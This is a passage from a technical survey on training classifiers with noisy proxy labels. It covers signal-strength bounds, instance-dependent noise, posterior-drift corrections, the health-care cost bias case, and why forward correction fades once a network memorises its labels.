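Jiang and colleagues call these results mixed. Retraining did better than the threshold by 0.008 on Adult. On business matching, it did worse by 0.005 with the hinge loss and better by 0.015 with the sigmoid loss, which is not convex and so falls outside the method's theory. If the test sets were a third of the data, as in the paper's other experiments on these datasets, the standard error of a single error rate would be about 0.004 on Adult and 0.007 on business matching, so neither improvement is conclusive. The same split would have put about 7,200 people and 2,600 business pairs in the clean sets, far more than setting a threshold requires. On business matching, moving the threshold achieved more than four-fifths of the best improvement.

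## Training on the proxy and leaving it uncorrected

Retraining brought only small gains on real proxies, so the proxy may not be worth correcting at all. Zhu and colleagues make the strongest argument for leaving it uncorrected. They prove that when a developer has only proxy labels and knows nothing about their errors, no method can guarantee much better results than ordinary training. They also trained a logistic regression that ignores label errors, and it beat most of the best published results on a benchmark of human labelling errors.

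### Relative signal strength

The argument depends on how clearly the proxy points to the right class in each case. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues define the relative signal strength at x as

(η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½),

or zero if this ratio is negative. The measure is positive when the proxy and the true label favour the same class and zero when they favour different ones.

With the earlier click rates, η̃ = 0.1 + 0.5η. A result that 90% of users would rate as good has a click probability of 0.55, so clicks favour the right class only slightly, and the signal strength is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. For a result that 70% would rate as good, which the usual threshold hides, the ratio is negative (−0.05/0.2), so the signal strength is zero.

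The ratio converts added error on the proxy labels into added error on the true labels. Choosing the less likely class at x adds |2η̃ − 1| to the error rate on proxy labels and |2η − 1| to the error rate on true labels. For the result with η = 0.9, these increases are 0.1 and 0.8. A small increase in error on the clicks for such results can therefore mean an increase eight times as large on the ratings.

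With more classes, the measure takes the gap between the highest proxy probability and each other class's proxy probability, divides it by the corresponding gap in the clean probabilities, and uses the smallest ratio. Suppose the clean probabilities are (0.05, 0.70, 0.25). A proxy with probabilities (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) has a signal strength of 0.69, and one with (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) has 0.67. The second proxy is more than ten times closer to the clean probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but by signal strength it is slightly worse for picking the most likely class.

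### What the bounds guarantee

Suppose the signal strength exceeds some number κ in all but a share ε of cases. The worst-case bound given earlier then applies: with K classes, any method that learns from n proxy labels alone can exceed the best achievable error by at least

ε(K − 1)/K + (a constant)/(κ√n),

and ordinary training never exceeds it by more than about

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where V measures the flexibility of the model. This upper bound assumes that the model can represent the best classifier for the proxy labels and that training minimises the number of mistakes on them. (Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy instead, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.)

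In the proof of the lower bound, the first term comes from a share ε of the cases, which Zhu and colleagues put at one point where the proxy label is always class 1 but the true label could be any of the K classes. The proxy data are the same whichever class is the true one, so a learner can only guess, and a random guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. A model trained the ordinary way always predicts class 1 there, which in the worst case is always wrong. The two bounds therefore differ by a factor of two in this term for two classes, but hardly at all for ten.

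The worst case can overstate the increase in error. A wrong decision on a result with η = 0.7 raises the chance of error on that result by only 40 percentage points, so if a tenth of all results were like this, the overall error rate would rise by four points instead of ten.

More data reduces the second term, but slowly where the signal is weak. If κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the developer needs 100 times as many proxy labels to keep this term the same size. The share ε also includes cases where the proxy favours the right class by a small margin, which a model would get right with enough data. Another theorem separates these cases from those that more data cannot fix. It assumes that the share of cases with signal strength at most κ is no more than ε + Cκ^α for every κ. The permanent error is then at most the share of cases where the two labels favour different classes, and the rest of the error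 shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2+2α)). With α = 1, halving the rest takes 16 times as much data.

### How many wrong labels ordinary training can tolerate

The simplest favourable case is symmetric noise with two classes. If every label flips with probability ρ, a classifier with true error R disagrees with the proxy labels at an expected rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R. When ρ is below one half, this rate rises with R, so the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected disagreement. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives this preserved ordering as the reason ordinary training works under purely random noise.

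Zhu and colleagues show that training can tolerate many more wrong labels when there are more classes. If every case clearly belongs to one class, a model trained on the proxy can still learn the right class as long as it is more common than any other proxy label for that case, even if error rates vary from case to case. With ten classes, nearly 90% of the labels can be wrong. They checked this by replacing labels of handwritten digits with random wrong ones and training a small network. Its accuracy was 99.0% with no wrong labels, 91.3% with 80% wrong, 84.9% with 85% wrong and 9.1% with 90% wrong.

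The artificial CIFAR-10 noise from the earlier sections makes only 30% of labels wrong but is much worse for ordinary training. In five of the ten classes, most images have the same wrong label, so the signal strength is zero for half the dataset.

### Two worlds that look the same

Im and Grigas (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They assume that the two flip rates sum to at most ρ for every case, and prove that the excess error of ordinary training is at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also prove that no method using only proxy labels can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16.

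Both of their bounds are proportional to ρ, but one is 48 times the other. In the click example, ρ is 0.5, so the upper bound is 150%, which rules nothing out. Signal strength is more precise because it depends on whether the errors change which class is favoured, and symmetric noise can flip many labels without changing that.

The construction behind their lower bound is very instructive, though. There are three kinds of case: one is always positive, one is always negative, and the third is uncertain. With ρ = 0.5, the uncertain cases could work in either of two ways:

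| | Share truly positive | Positives with a negative proxy label | Negatives with a positive proxy label | Share with a positive proxy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2/3 | 25% | 0% | 1/2 |
| World B | 1/3 | 0% | 25% | 1/2 |

The proxy data are identical in worlds A and B, but the right prediction is positive in A and negative in B. The certain cases do not help distinguish the two worlds. Under class-conditional noise they would be enough to recover the flip rates, but here the rates for the uncertain cases may differ from the rates elsewhere.

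A developer who obtains true labels for 25 of the uncertain cases and goes with the majority will choose correctly about 96% of the time. The theorem is therefore a reason to collect a clean set, and Im and Grigas conclude that learning in this setting requires either clean samples or stronger assumptions.

### Human labelling errors on CIFAR-N

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training a large network directly on noisy labels often leads to overfitting. They therefore extracted features from each image with DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and trained a logistic regression to predict the noisy labels from those features. They chose the regression's settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels and used no true labels at any step.

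They tested this on CIFAR-N, which replaces the training labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators. Each CIFAR-10 image has three such labels. The "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever at least one annotator made a mistake, so 40% of its labels are wrong. The table compares test accuracy with that of ProMix and DivideMix, two methods designed for noisy labels. ProMix was the strongest competitor in every column of the benchmark's leaderboard.

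| Training labels | DivideMix | ProMix | Logistic regression on DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, combined labels | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 95.2 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10, worst labels | 92.6 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 71.1 | 73.8 | 83.2 |

The uncorrected model had the highest accuracy except on the worst labels. However, this result mostly reflects the features, which came from DINOv2, a model trained on far more images than CIFAR contains. When Zhu and colleagues instead used features from a smaller network trained without labels on the CIFAR images, accuracy fell to 91.7% with one annotator's labels and 58.0% on CIFAR-100, both below every leaderboard method in the comparison.

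A fairer test of ignoring the noise keeps the features fixed and changes only the training method. On DINOv2 features, the best of four noise-robust methods beat ordinary training by less than half a point on the less noisy CIFAR-10 labels and by about one point on the worst labels (96.7% compared with 95.7%). On CIFAR-100, ordinary training beat all four. Ignoring the noise therefore made little difference here, but the noise itself still lowered accuracy, since the same regression trained on true labels reached 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on CIFAR-100.

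On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which fits the theory. Zhu and colleagues trained one regression on true labels and one on the worst labels, and used their outputs as estimates of η and η̃. The most probable class differed between the two for at most an estimated 4% of images, even though 40% of the worst labels were wrong. Despite human errors, the correct label evidently tends to remain the most common one for these photographs.

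Artificial noise that depended on the image did more harm than symmetric noise. The regression still reached 98.2% with 30% of labels wrong, but with 50% wrong it reached only 74.7%, compared with 99.1% under symmetric noise at the same rate.

### When good features are not enough

Two later papers show that a simple classifier on fixed features can still do badly. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained logistic regressions on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using features from networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With symmetric noise in 40% of the labels, accuracy on one set of features fell from 88.8% to 49.0%. Each image's true class is still its most likely label under this noise, so the drop in accuracy comes from fitting a small sample too closely. With 1,280 features for each of ten classes, the regression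 had more weights than training images.

The remedy was stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small. Wang and Zhang used 1,000 held-out images with true labels to choose the regularisation strength, and reached 85.9% by training on the other 4,000 images, which had noisy labels. A clean set can therefore help even when the developer corrects neither the labels nor the loss. Held-out proxy labels would probably have worked too, because symmetric noise preserves the ordering of classifiers, but the errors in a real proxy may not.

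Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained classifiers on DINOv2 features of medical images and measured balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error. On a dataset of skin lesions, symmetric noise in 40% of the labels reduced a linear classifier's score from 62.2% to 40.9%. At that noise level, an ordinary two-layer network scored 45.4%, and a network trained with early-learning regularisation, which discourages the model from abandoning its predictions from early in training, scored 55.6%.

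The imbalance between diagnoses probably explains part of this damage. The dataset has 12,875 images of ordinary moles and 239 of a rare growth called dermatofibroma. If 40% of the images in each class get one of the seven other labels at random, about 740 moles are labeled "dermatofibroma", while only about 140 dermatofibromas keep that label. The bounds concern plain accuracy, which such a rare class would hardly affect.

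Class imbalance is a weaker explanation for Li and Wang's results on blood cells, where the classes were more even. They swapped labels between similar-looking cell types at a rate of 40%. The ordinary network fell from 98.5% to 82.3%, while early-learning regularisation kept 96.3% without using true labels in its loss. If 40% of lymphocytes are labelled "monocyte", the true label is still more likely for a clear lymphocyte, but the signal strength is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The lower bound does not rule out the gain from early-learning regularisation, because it covers the worst case over a family of problems. No method beats ordinary training by much in that case, but a particular dataset can be much easier. On CIFAR-N, the same regularisation gave no improvement over ordinary training on any of the CIFAR-10 labels.

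### Information that the bounds leave out

The bounds apply to a learner who sees only features and proxy labels. Any further information about how the labels arose can change the result, even without a clean set. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from some of the same researchers, studies labels from many sources when the model also has information about each source. Suppose the right predictions for two randomly chosen sources differ in at least a share ε of cases, and the most likely class always leads by a probability of at least γ. Using the source information then lowers the best achievable error by at least γε/2. With a lead of 0.4 and disagreement in 30% of cases, the error falls by at least six percentage points.

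In one test, on sentences whose sentiment annotators often disagreed about, adding the annotator's demographic profile to the text raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. On product reviews, adding a sample of the reviewer's other reviews raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. The goal in both tests was to predict each person's own label, so the results do not show that a proxy can be turned into a different true label this way. They are still some reason to record where each proxy label came from, such as the slot in which a search result appeared.

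A clean set changes the problem more directly. In the click example, every result with η between 0.5 and 0.8 has zero signal strength, yet the corrected threshold of 0.35 classifies them all correctly. Zero signal strength therefore means that the proxy favours the wrong class, but the proxy can still contain useful information.

Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, extend this idea to flip rates that vary with the features. Their clean set has both the true and the proxy label for each case, so they can estimate the two flip rates and compute a threshold on η̃ for each x. They relabel only the proxy cases where η̃ is safely away from the threshold, because errors in the estimated rates could put the others on the wrong side. For the remaining cases, they either ask experts for a few more true labels or draw labels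 at random during training to reflect the uncertainty.

### Goals other than accuracy

Relative signal strength concerns only the most likely class. Suppose every result has at most a 40% chance of being good, and therefore at most a 30% chance of being clicked. "Not good" is then the more likely class for every result, whether judged by clicks or ratings, so ε is zero. Ordinary training with the usual threshold quickly learns to reject everything, which maximises accuracy but gives a G-mean of 0. Raising the G-mean requires a lower threshold, and the argument for leaving the proxy uncorrected doesn't show how to find it.

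The same is true of probabilities. If 20% of labels flip at random, a case with η = 0.9 has a proxy probability of 0.74. The predicted class is still right, but anyone who uses 0.74 to weigh costs, for example to decide whether a follow-up test is worthwhile, may get the wrong answer.

### Proxies that measure something else

The CIFAR-N annotators were trying to give the true label, and most of them usually succeeded, but clicks, purchases and billing records come from people with other goals. In the position model, no result in slot 8 has a click probability above 0.3, so every result there that most users would rate as good has zero signal strength. In slot 1, this happens only for results with η between 0.5 and about 0.56. More generally, if a proxy is positive less than half the time even for obvious positives, an uncorrected model that learns it perfectly will predict "negative" for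 every case.

The unmarried men in the census data are a real example. On the business-matching data, moving the threshold cut the error by about nine percentage points compared with leaving the proxy uncorrected, so it must have changed the decision for at least that share of pairs.

A developer cannot tell from the proxy data whether a new proxy behaves more like the CIFAR-N annotators or the phone numbers, but can find out with a modest clean set. Suppose an uncorrected model and a corrected one disagree on 5% of cases. In a clean set of 500 that was not used to fit the correction, they will disagree on about 25, and the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about one percentage point. A developer could usually detect a gain of three points or more with a clean set of that size, and if no gain appears, it is sensible to leave the model uncorrected.

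## Whether the proxy ranks cases as the true label would

A clean set can show that an uncorrected model makes too many mistakes, but the right remedy depends on the kind of mistake. The approaches first disagree about the order in which the proxy ranks cases. One new threshold is enough if the proxy ranks cases as the true label would, but no single threshold can correct a wrong order. The threshold-moving that Jiang and colleagues recommend therefore suits proxies that keep the order. The cluster-specific weights of Hiranandani and colleagues need more clean labels and are worth using mainly when the order is wrong.

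### Two groups with opposite errors

Suppose a search engine has two equally large groups of results. Pages in group A have dull titles, and users click on 60% of the good ones and 10% of the others. Pages in group B have sensational titles, and users click on 90% of the good ones and 40% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates (ρ₊, ρ₋) | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Click probability η̃ | 0.1 + 0.5η | 0.4 + 0.5η |
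| One result from the group | η = 0.6, η̃ = 0.4 | η = 0.4, η̃ = 0.6 |
| Correct threshold on η̃ | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The engine should show the result from A, which 60% of users would rate as good, and hide the one from B. But the result from B has the higher click probability, so any single threshold that admits the result from A also admits the one from B. Separate thresholds of 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B classify these two and every other result correctly.

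If η takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often in both groups, the best single threshold is 0.5, which the uncorrected model already uses. A developer who tried only moving that threshold would see no improvement and might conclude that the proxy needed no correction. But the error rate at 0.5 is 34%, compared with 25% for the two separate thresholds. The ranking is also worse. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, is 0.73 when cases are ordered by η̃ and 0.83 when they are ordered by η.

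### Noise that spares accuracy and noise that spares ranking

*Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2018) shows how much the noise can vary from case to case without doing this kind of damage. It proves one theorem about accuracy and another about ranking, each under its own conditions. Both apply to a model flexible enough to learn η̃ from plentiful proxy data.

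For accuracy, the flip rate at each x must be the same for both true classes and must stay below one half. It can otherwise vary with the features in any way. If ρ(x) is the shared rate, then

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − ½).

The factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so η̃ is above one half exactly when η is. The usual threshold of one half therefore still gives the most accurate decisions, even though blurry photographs can have far more wrong labels than sharp ones. The theorem also shows that a model's excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess error on proxy labels, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. If that rate is 40%, a model one percentage point less accurate than the best possible on proxy labels is at most five points less accurate than the best possible on true labels.

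This kind of noise can still change the order of cases. A case with η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4 has a proxy probability of 0.58, while a case with η = 0.7 and no noise has 0.7. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, but they are in the wrong order. The noise therefore harms metrics whose best threshold is not 0.5. For instance, a threshold of 0.2 on η corresponds to 0.2 on η̃ where the labels are clean and to 0.44 where 40% of them flip. Class-conditional noise has the opposite effect, harming accuracy but not balanced error.

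The ranking theorem lets the flip rates differ between the classes. It covers what Menon and colleagues call boundary-consistent noise, which has three conditions:

- The flip rates depend on a case only through a score that orders cases as η does.
- Both flip rates are highest where η is close to one half, and never rise as cases become clearer in either direction.
- The flip rate for positives minus the flip rate for negatives never increases as the score rises.

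Annotators who make most of their mistakes on hard cases could plausibly meet these conditions. If they do, the proxy probability rises with η, so the best possible ranking for the proxy label is also the best possible for the true label.

Without the third condition, the proxy can rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose users click on every good result. They never click on a bad result when η is above 0.5, but they click on 40% of bad results when η is 0.5 or lower. A result with η = 0.45 then has a click probability of 0.67, while a better result with η = 0.6 has a click probability of only 0.6. If instead good results below the boundary lose 40% of their clicks, the order doesn't change, because this only lowers click probabilities that were already lower than those above the boundary.

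The two-group example violates the condition about the score because its flip rates depend on the type of title, not on how clear-cut the result is. Flip rates that depend on position on the results page violate it too.

| Noise | Most accurate decisions | Ranking by η̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | One threshold, often not 0.5 | Correct |
| Equal flip rates for both classes at each x, below 0.5 | Threshold of 0.5 | Can be wrong |
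| Boundary-consistent | One threshold, often not 0.5 | Correct |
| Two groups with opposite errors | No single threshold | Wrong |

A model can also be trained on labels with boundary-consistent noise. If η is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, and the flip rates depend on the same sum, then η̃ is a different increasing function of that sum. An algorithm called Isotron alternates between adjusting the weights and fitting the best increasing function, so it can be used without knowing the flip rates. Menon and colleagues tested it on handwritten 6s and 7s with artificial noise of this kind. At the highest noise level it reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for logistic regression. On 0s and 9s, the gap was only about two points.

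They also ran Isotron on 12 standard datasets without adding noise. It beat two other linear methods on nine of them, which they took as a sign that real labelling errors resemble their model. This is weak evidence, because the datasets have no separate true labels and a flexible curve can improve the fit for other reasons.

### Why proxy labels cannot reveal the flip rates

A developer cannot check the conditions of either theorem with proxy data alone. Even one who knew η̃(x) exactly would have one number at each x and three unknowns, η(x) and the two flip rates. A result with η = 0.8 in group A and a result with η = 0.2 in group B would both have a click probability of 0.5.

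Under class-conditional noise, a developer can calculate the flip rates from the range of the proxy probabilities, provided that some cases are certain. If the developer pooled groups A and B, the click probabilities would range from 0.1 to 0.9. This would imply flip rates of 10% in both directions and a threshold of 0.5, so the data would appear to have mild symmetric noise, which is about the most harmless kind. If the developer treated each group separately, the ranges would be 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9, and their midpoints would be the correct thresholds. This requires no true labels, but the developer has to know that the groups matter and that each contains some certain cases.

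Clean cases that also carry their proxy labels provide the missing information. The 2026 method of Zhu and colleagues uses it to set a separate threshold for each x. By their first theorem, if the rates are constants, the clean set's contribution to the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of clean cases. If the rates vary with x, that contribution shrinks only as fast as the chosen learner can estimate two functions, each from the clean cases of one true class. With complicated inputs, this may be nearly as hard as learning η directly from the clean set. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the rates both as constants and as functions of x, then keeping whichever version does better in validation.

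### Assumptions that make a few clean labels enough

A developer with only a few hundred clean labels has to assume something about how η̃ relates to η. Statisticians who study posterior drift have proposed several such assumptions, which vary in how much they let η̃ differ from η.

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume a shared decision boundary, so the proxy and the true label favour the same class in every case. They also limit how weak the proxy's preference can be:

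|η̃(x) − ½| ≥ C |η(x) − ½|^γ

for some positive constants C and γ. Noise with equal flip rates for both classes satisfies this with γ = 1, provided the rates stay clear of one half. A larger γ means that the proxy's signal fades faster near the boundary. Cai and Wei prove that, apart from constants, n proxy labels are then worth

n^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d))

true labels, where d is the number of features and β, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly η varies. With γ = 1, the exponent is 1 and each proxy label is worth a fixed fraction of a true one. With γ = 2, β = 1 and four features, the exponent is 0.75, so a million clicks are worth about 32,000 ratings.

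Clean labels help under this assumption but are not essential, because the usual threshold is already correct. Cai and Wei's example is crowdsourcing, where workers' answers should be no worse than guesses, which is reasonable to expect of people who are trying to give the true label. The assumption fails for clicks even within group A, where a result with η = 0.6 has a click probability of 0.4.

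Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, let the boundary move, but only in a simple way:

log-odds of η(x) = log-odds of η̃(x) + b·z(x).

Here z(x) is a short list of features that the developer chooses, and b contains one coefficient for each. The proxy-trained model supplies the log-odds of η̃, and a logistic regression on the clean set estimates b. The error from the clean set depends on the number of coefficients relative to the number of clean labels, however complicated η̃ is. But if the clean set is fixed, some error remains no matter how much proxy data is added.

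In the two-group example, z(x) would contain an indicator for each group. The model is slightly wrong because flip rates do not shift the log-odds by exactly the same amount in every case. But with η spread evenly and plenty of clean labels, the fitted shifts give thresholds of about 0.33 and 0.67. The error rate is then about 0.1 percentage points above the best possible, while a single threshold leaves it nine points above.

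Maity and colleagues tested the method on UK Biobank health records, predicting whether a participant would die within ten years. They had records for 233,810 participants who identified as white and 10,699 who identified as Asian, and they wanted accurate predictions for the Asian participants. The mismatch was between two populations rather than between a proxy label and a true one, but the mathematics is the same. The table gives results for the Asian participants.

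| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | Area under ROC curve | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, white participants | 0.680 | 0.775 | 0.769 | 0.728 |
| Logistic regression, Asian participants | 0.640 | 0.762 | 0.751 | 0.701 |
| Logistic regression, adjusted | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.745 |
| Random forest, white participants | 0.500 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.671 |
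| Random forest, Asian participants | 0.480 | 0.848 | 0.805 | 0.664 |
| Random forest, adjusted | 0.820 | 0.701 | 0.814 | 0.761 |

The adjustment raised the random forest's balanced accuracy by nine points over the model trained on white participants, but the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.814, so the adjusted model evidently did not rank people better. It detected more of the deaths but also produced more false alarms, and a lower threshold would probably have done the same. The gain for logistic regression is too small to mean much. Every true positive rate in the table is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that the test data contained about 50 deaths. The rise from 0.680 to 0.740 would then amount to three people.

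*Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (Wang and Ning, 2025) makes an assumption about the decision boundary instead of the probabilities, namely that moving the proxy's boundary can give the true label's boundary. The developer first fits a boundary to the large dataset and chooses a family of movements, such as translations and rotations. Changing the threshold of a linear model cannot rotate its boundary. The developer then uses half of the clean labels to find the movement that gives the fewest errors, and the other half to choose between the moved boundary, the original one and one learned from clean labels alone. This choice limits the damage if the assumption is wrong.

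Known groups are the simplest structure to handle, since each can have its own threshold or correction weights. Finding out which groups matter is harder, but a developer can check this directly with a clean set by taking the cases for which the model outputs about 0.5 and comparing the share in each group whose true label is positive. In the example, these shares are 80% in A and 20% in B, so 25 cases from each group would be plenty to detect the difference. Reliably detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 400 from each.

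### Benchmarks for noise that varies between cases

Researchers usually test methods on artificial noise, much of which follows a single transition matrix. Islam and colleagues produced 90 alternatives by degrading photographs, handwritten digits and census records. To measure how far each departs from a single matrix, they averaged the squared distance between each case's distribution of proxy labels and the average distribution for its true class. This average is zero under class-conditional noise and was above zero in every setting they evaluated.

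A higher error rate did not always mean more variation between cases. Severe pixelation made 58% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong and scored 0.219, while moderate glass blur made 65% wrong and scored 0.191. Once the damage is bad enough, many images get mislabelled in the same way. For instance, heavy noise often pushed labels from many classes towards "frog", and blur often pushed them towards "cat".

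Islam and colleagues also compared their labels with the spread of answers people give for the same photographs. At error rates of about 11%, their labels were at a distance of 0.13 to 0.15 from the human answers, compared with 0.18 for an earlier benchmark that used unreliable classifiers as raters. At about 47%, the distances were 0.49 for their labels and 0.74 for the earlier benchmark. Although their labels were closer to the human answers, ordinary training reached similar accuracy on both benchmarks up to an error rate of about 20%.

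The measure shows how much the transition matrix varies, but not how much harm that variation does. Noise with equal flip rates for both classes can vary widely without changing any accurate decision. To predict whether a new threshold would be enough, a benchmark would also have to report how often η and η̃ rank a pair of cases differently.

### Health-care costs as a label for illness

The best-known example of a proxy that ranked people differently from the true label comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's health-care costs. The health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

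Cost is a natural proxy for illness because insurers record it for everyone and sick people usually cost more. But Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so the same illness leads to less spending. Obermeyer and colleagues used signs of uncontrolled illness to show that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

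The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, so more cost data would not have helped. A different cut-off would not have helped either. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme directly, and those above the 55th could join after a consultation with a clinician. Lowering either figure would have admitted more people, but still in order of expected cost. Separate cut-offs for the two groups could have corrected the balance between them, but each group's places would still have gone to the members with the highest expected costs, who were not necessarily the sickest.

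The researchers instead changed the label. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a replacement. The new label combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

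The records already contained diagnoses for the whole population, so this repair needed neither a transition matrix nor a small clean set. A search engine has no similar substitute for ratings. The new label is still a proxy, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. A count of recorded conditions could therefore understate illness in the same group that costs did, though probably by less.

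### Causal criteria for a biased label

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) sets out conditions for recognising a proxy like health-care cost. It judges a model by sufficiency, which requires that among cases with the same score, the true label is equally common in every group. Otherwise, a single threshold on the score amounts to a different threshold on true need for each group. The check above, on clean cases with an output of about 0.5, tests sufficiency at one score.

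Whether a proxy is biased depends on the direction of cause and effect between it and the true label. Some proxies are effects of the true label, as cost is an effect of illness. Others, such as a short-term outcome that stands in for a long-term one, cause the true label or at least come before it.

| Position of the proxy | The proxy is unbiased if | What a developer can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
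| Effect of the true label | Among cases with the same true label, the proxy does not depend on the group | A model that violates sufficiency on the proxy also violates it on the true label |
| Cause of the true label | Among cases with the same proxy label, the true label does not depend on the group | A model that satisfies sufficiency on the proxy also satisfies it on the true label |

Cost fails the test for effects because equally ill patients have different costs depending on race. Clicks also fail it in the two-group example, where users click on 60% of good results in one group and 90% in the other.

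Without further assumptions, a difference between groups on an unbiased proxy implies a difference on the true label, but equal results on the proxy don't show equal results on the true label, because noise in the proxy can hide a real difference. In a simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues with two unbiased proxies, a model trained on a third, biased proxy violated sufficiency on both, but the violation looked smaller on the noisier one.

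Mhasawade and colleagues then returned to the health-care case, using 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained one model to predict cost without using race as a feature. At the 55th percentile of its score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Someone who checked the model only on costs might add race as a feature to remove the cost difference. When the researchers did this, average costs at that percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

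In the two-group search example, predicting the proxy better can make decisions about the true label worse. Suppose the other features determine η but carry no information about a result's group. A model without the group as a feature learns the average of the two click probabilities, 0.25 + 0.5η. This average rises with η and crosses 0.5 when η does, so the model makes the best possible decisions, with an error rate of 25%. Adding the group as a feature improves the model's click predictions but raises its error rate on ratings to 34% if the threshold stays at 0.5. The feature becomes useful once the developer has enough true labels to set a threshold for each group. In medical records, other features are partly predictive of race, which may be one reason why the model without race as a feature was still biased.

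To apply these criteria, a developer needs either a causal account of how the proxy arises or a second label they can trust. Mhasawade and colleagues assumed that chronic conditions were unbiased, which their data could not test, and they leave open how to detect a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available. A clean set would provide the trusted label if it contained enough cases from each group, but a small random sample may contain very few from the groups that matter most.

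## Whether corrections made during training survive memorisation

When a proxy ranks cases wrongly, choosing a single new threshold cannot fix the model's ranking, which is a reason to correct the model during training. But a large network trained for long enough can memorise its proxy labels, including the wrong ones, and researchers disagree about whether a correction still has any effect once this has happened.

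Researchers usually attribute the weak results of forward correction, which builds T into the training loss, to the difficulty of estimating T. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) calls this an inherent limit of such methods, and *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* adds that the estimates often have high variance. If that were the whole problem, a clean set large enough to estimate T accurately would solve it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that putting T into the loss reduces overfitting, because the model no longer has to match the wrong labels directly.

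### Forward correction with the exact transition matrix

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested the usual explanation by removing the estimation problem. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 themselves, so they could give forward correction the exact T. They used symmetric noise at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, and a 40% rate of errors between similar classes such as cats and dogs. They also approximated instance-dependent noise by dividing the images into 50 groups, each with its own matrix. They left out the extra techniques that noisy-label methods often include, and trained an 18-layer network for up to 800 epochs, compared with 120 in their standard runs.

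Accuracy on clean test images peaked early and then fell for both networks. The network corrected with the exact T reached a higher peak than the uncorrected one, especially on CIFAR-100, but by the end of the longest runs the two were about equally accurate.

### What memorisation does to the corrected loss

The search example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of users would rate each of ten results as good. With the earlier click rates, each result has a click probability of 0.5, so suppose that five get a click. Forward correction compares the clicks with 0.1 + 0.5q, where q is the model's probability of "good". If the model has to give all ten results the same q, the loss is lowest at the correct value, q = 0.8.

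A flexible network can give each result its own q, because no two results have exactly the same features. The loss is −log(0.1 + 0.5q) for a clicked result, which is lowest at q = 1, and −log(0.9 − 0.5q) for an unclicked result, which is lowest at q = 0.

| | q for clicked results | q for unclicked results | Average training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same q for all ten | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Separate q for each | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

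Training therefore lowers the loss by moving the network away from the right answer. The engine then hides five results it should show, and an uncorrected network that memorised the clicks would hide the same five.

The correction does help before that point. At q = 0.8, an unclicked result pushes an uncorrected model's log-odds down with a gradient of size 0.8, while a clicked result pushes them up with a gradient of only 0.2. Forward correction reduces both to 0.16, so they cancel as long as the results share an output. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the correction weakens the push from wrong labels. But once the network can treat each result separately, nothing cancels that weaker push, and with enough training the model ends up where it would have without the correction.

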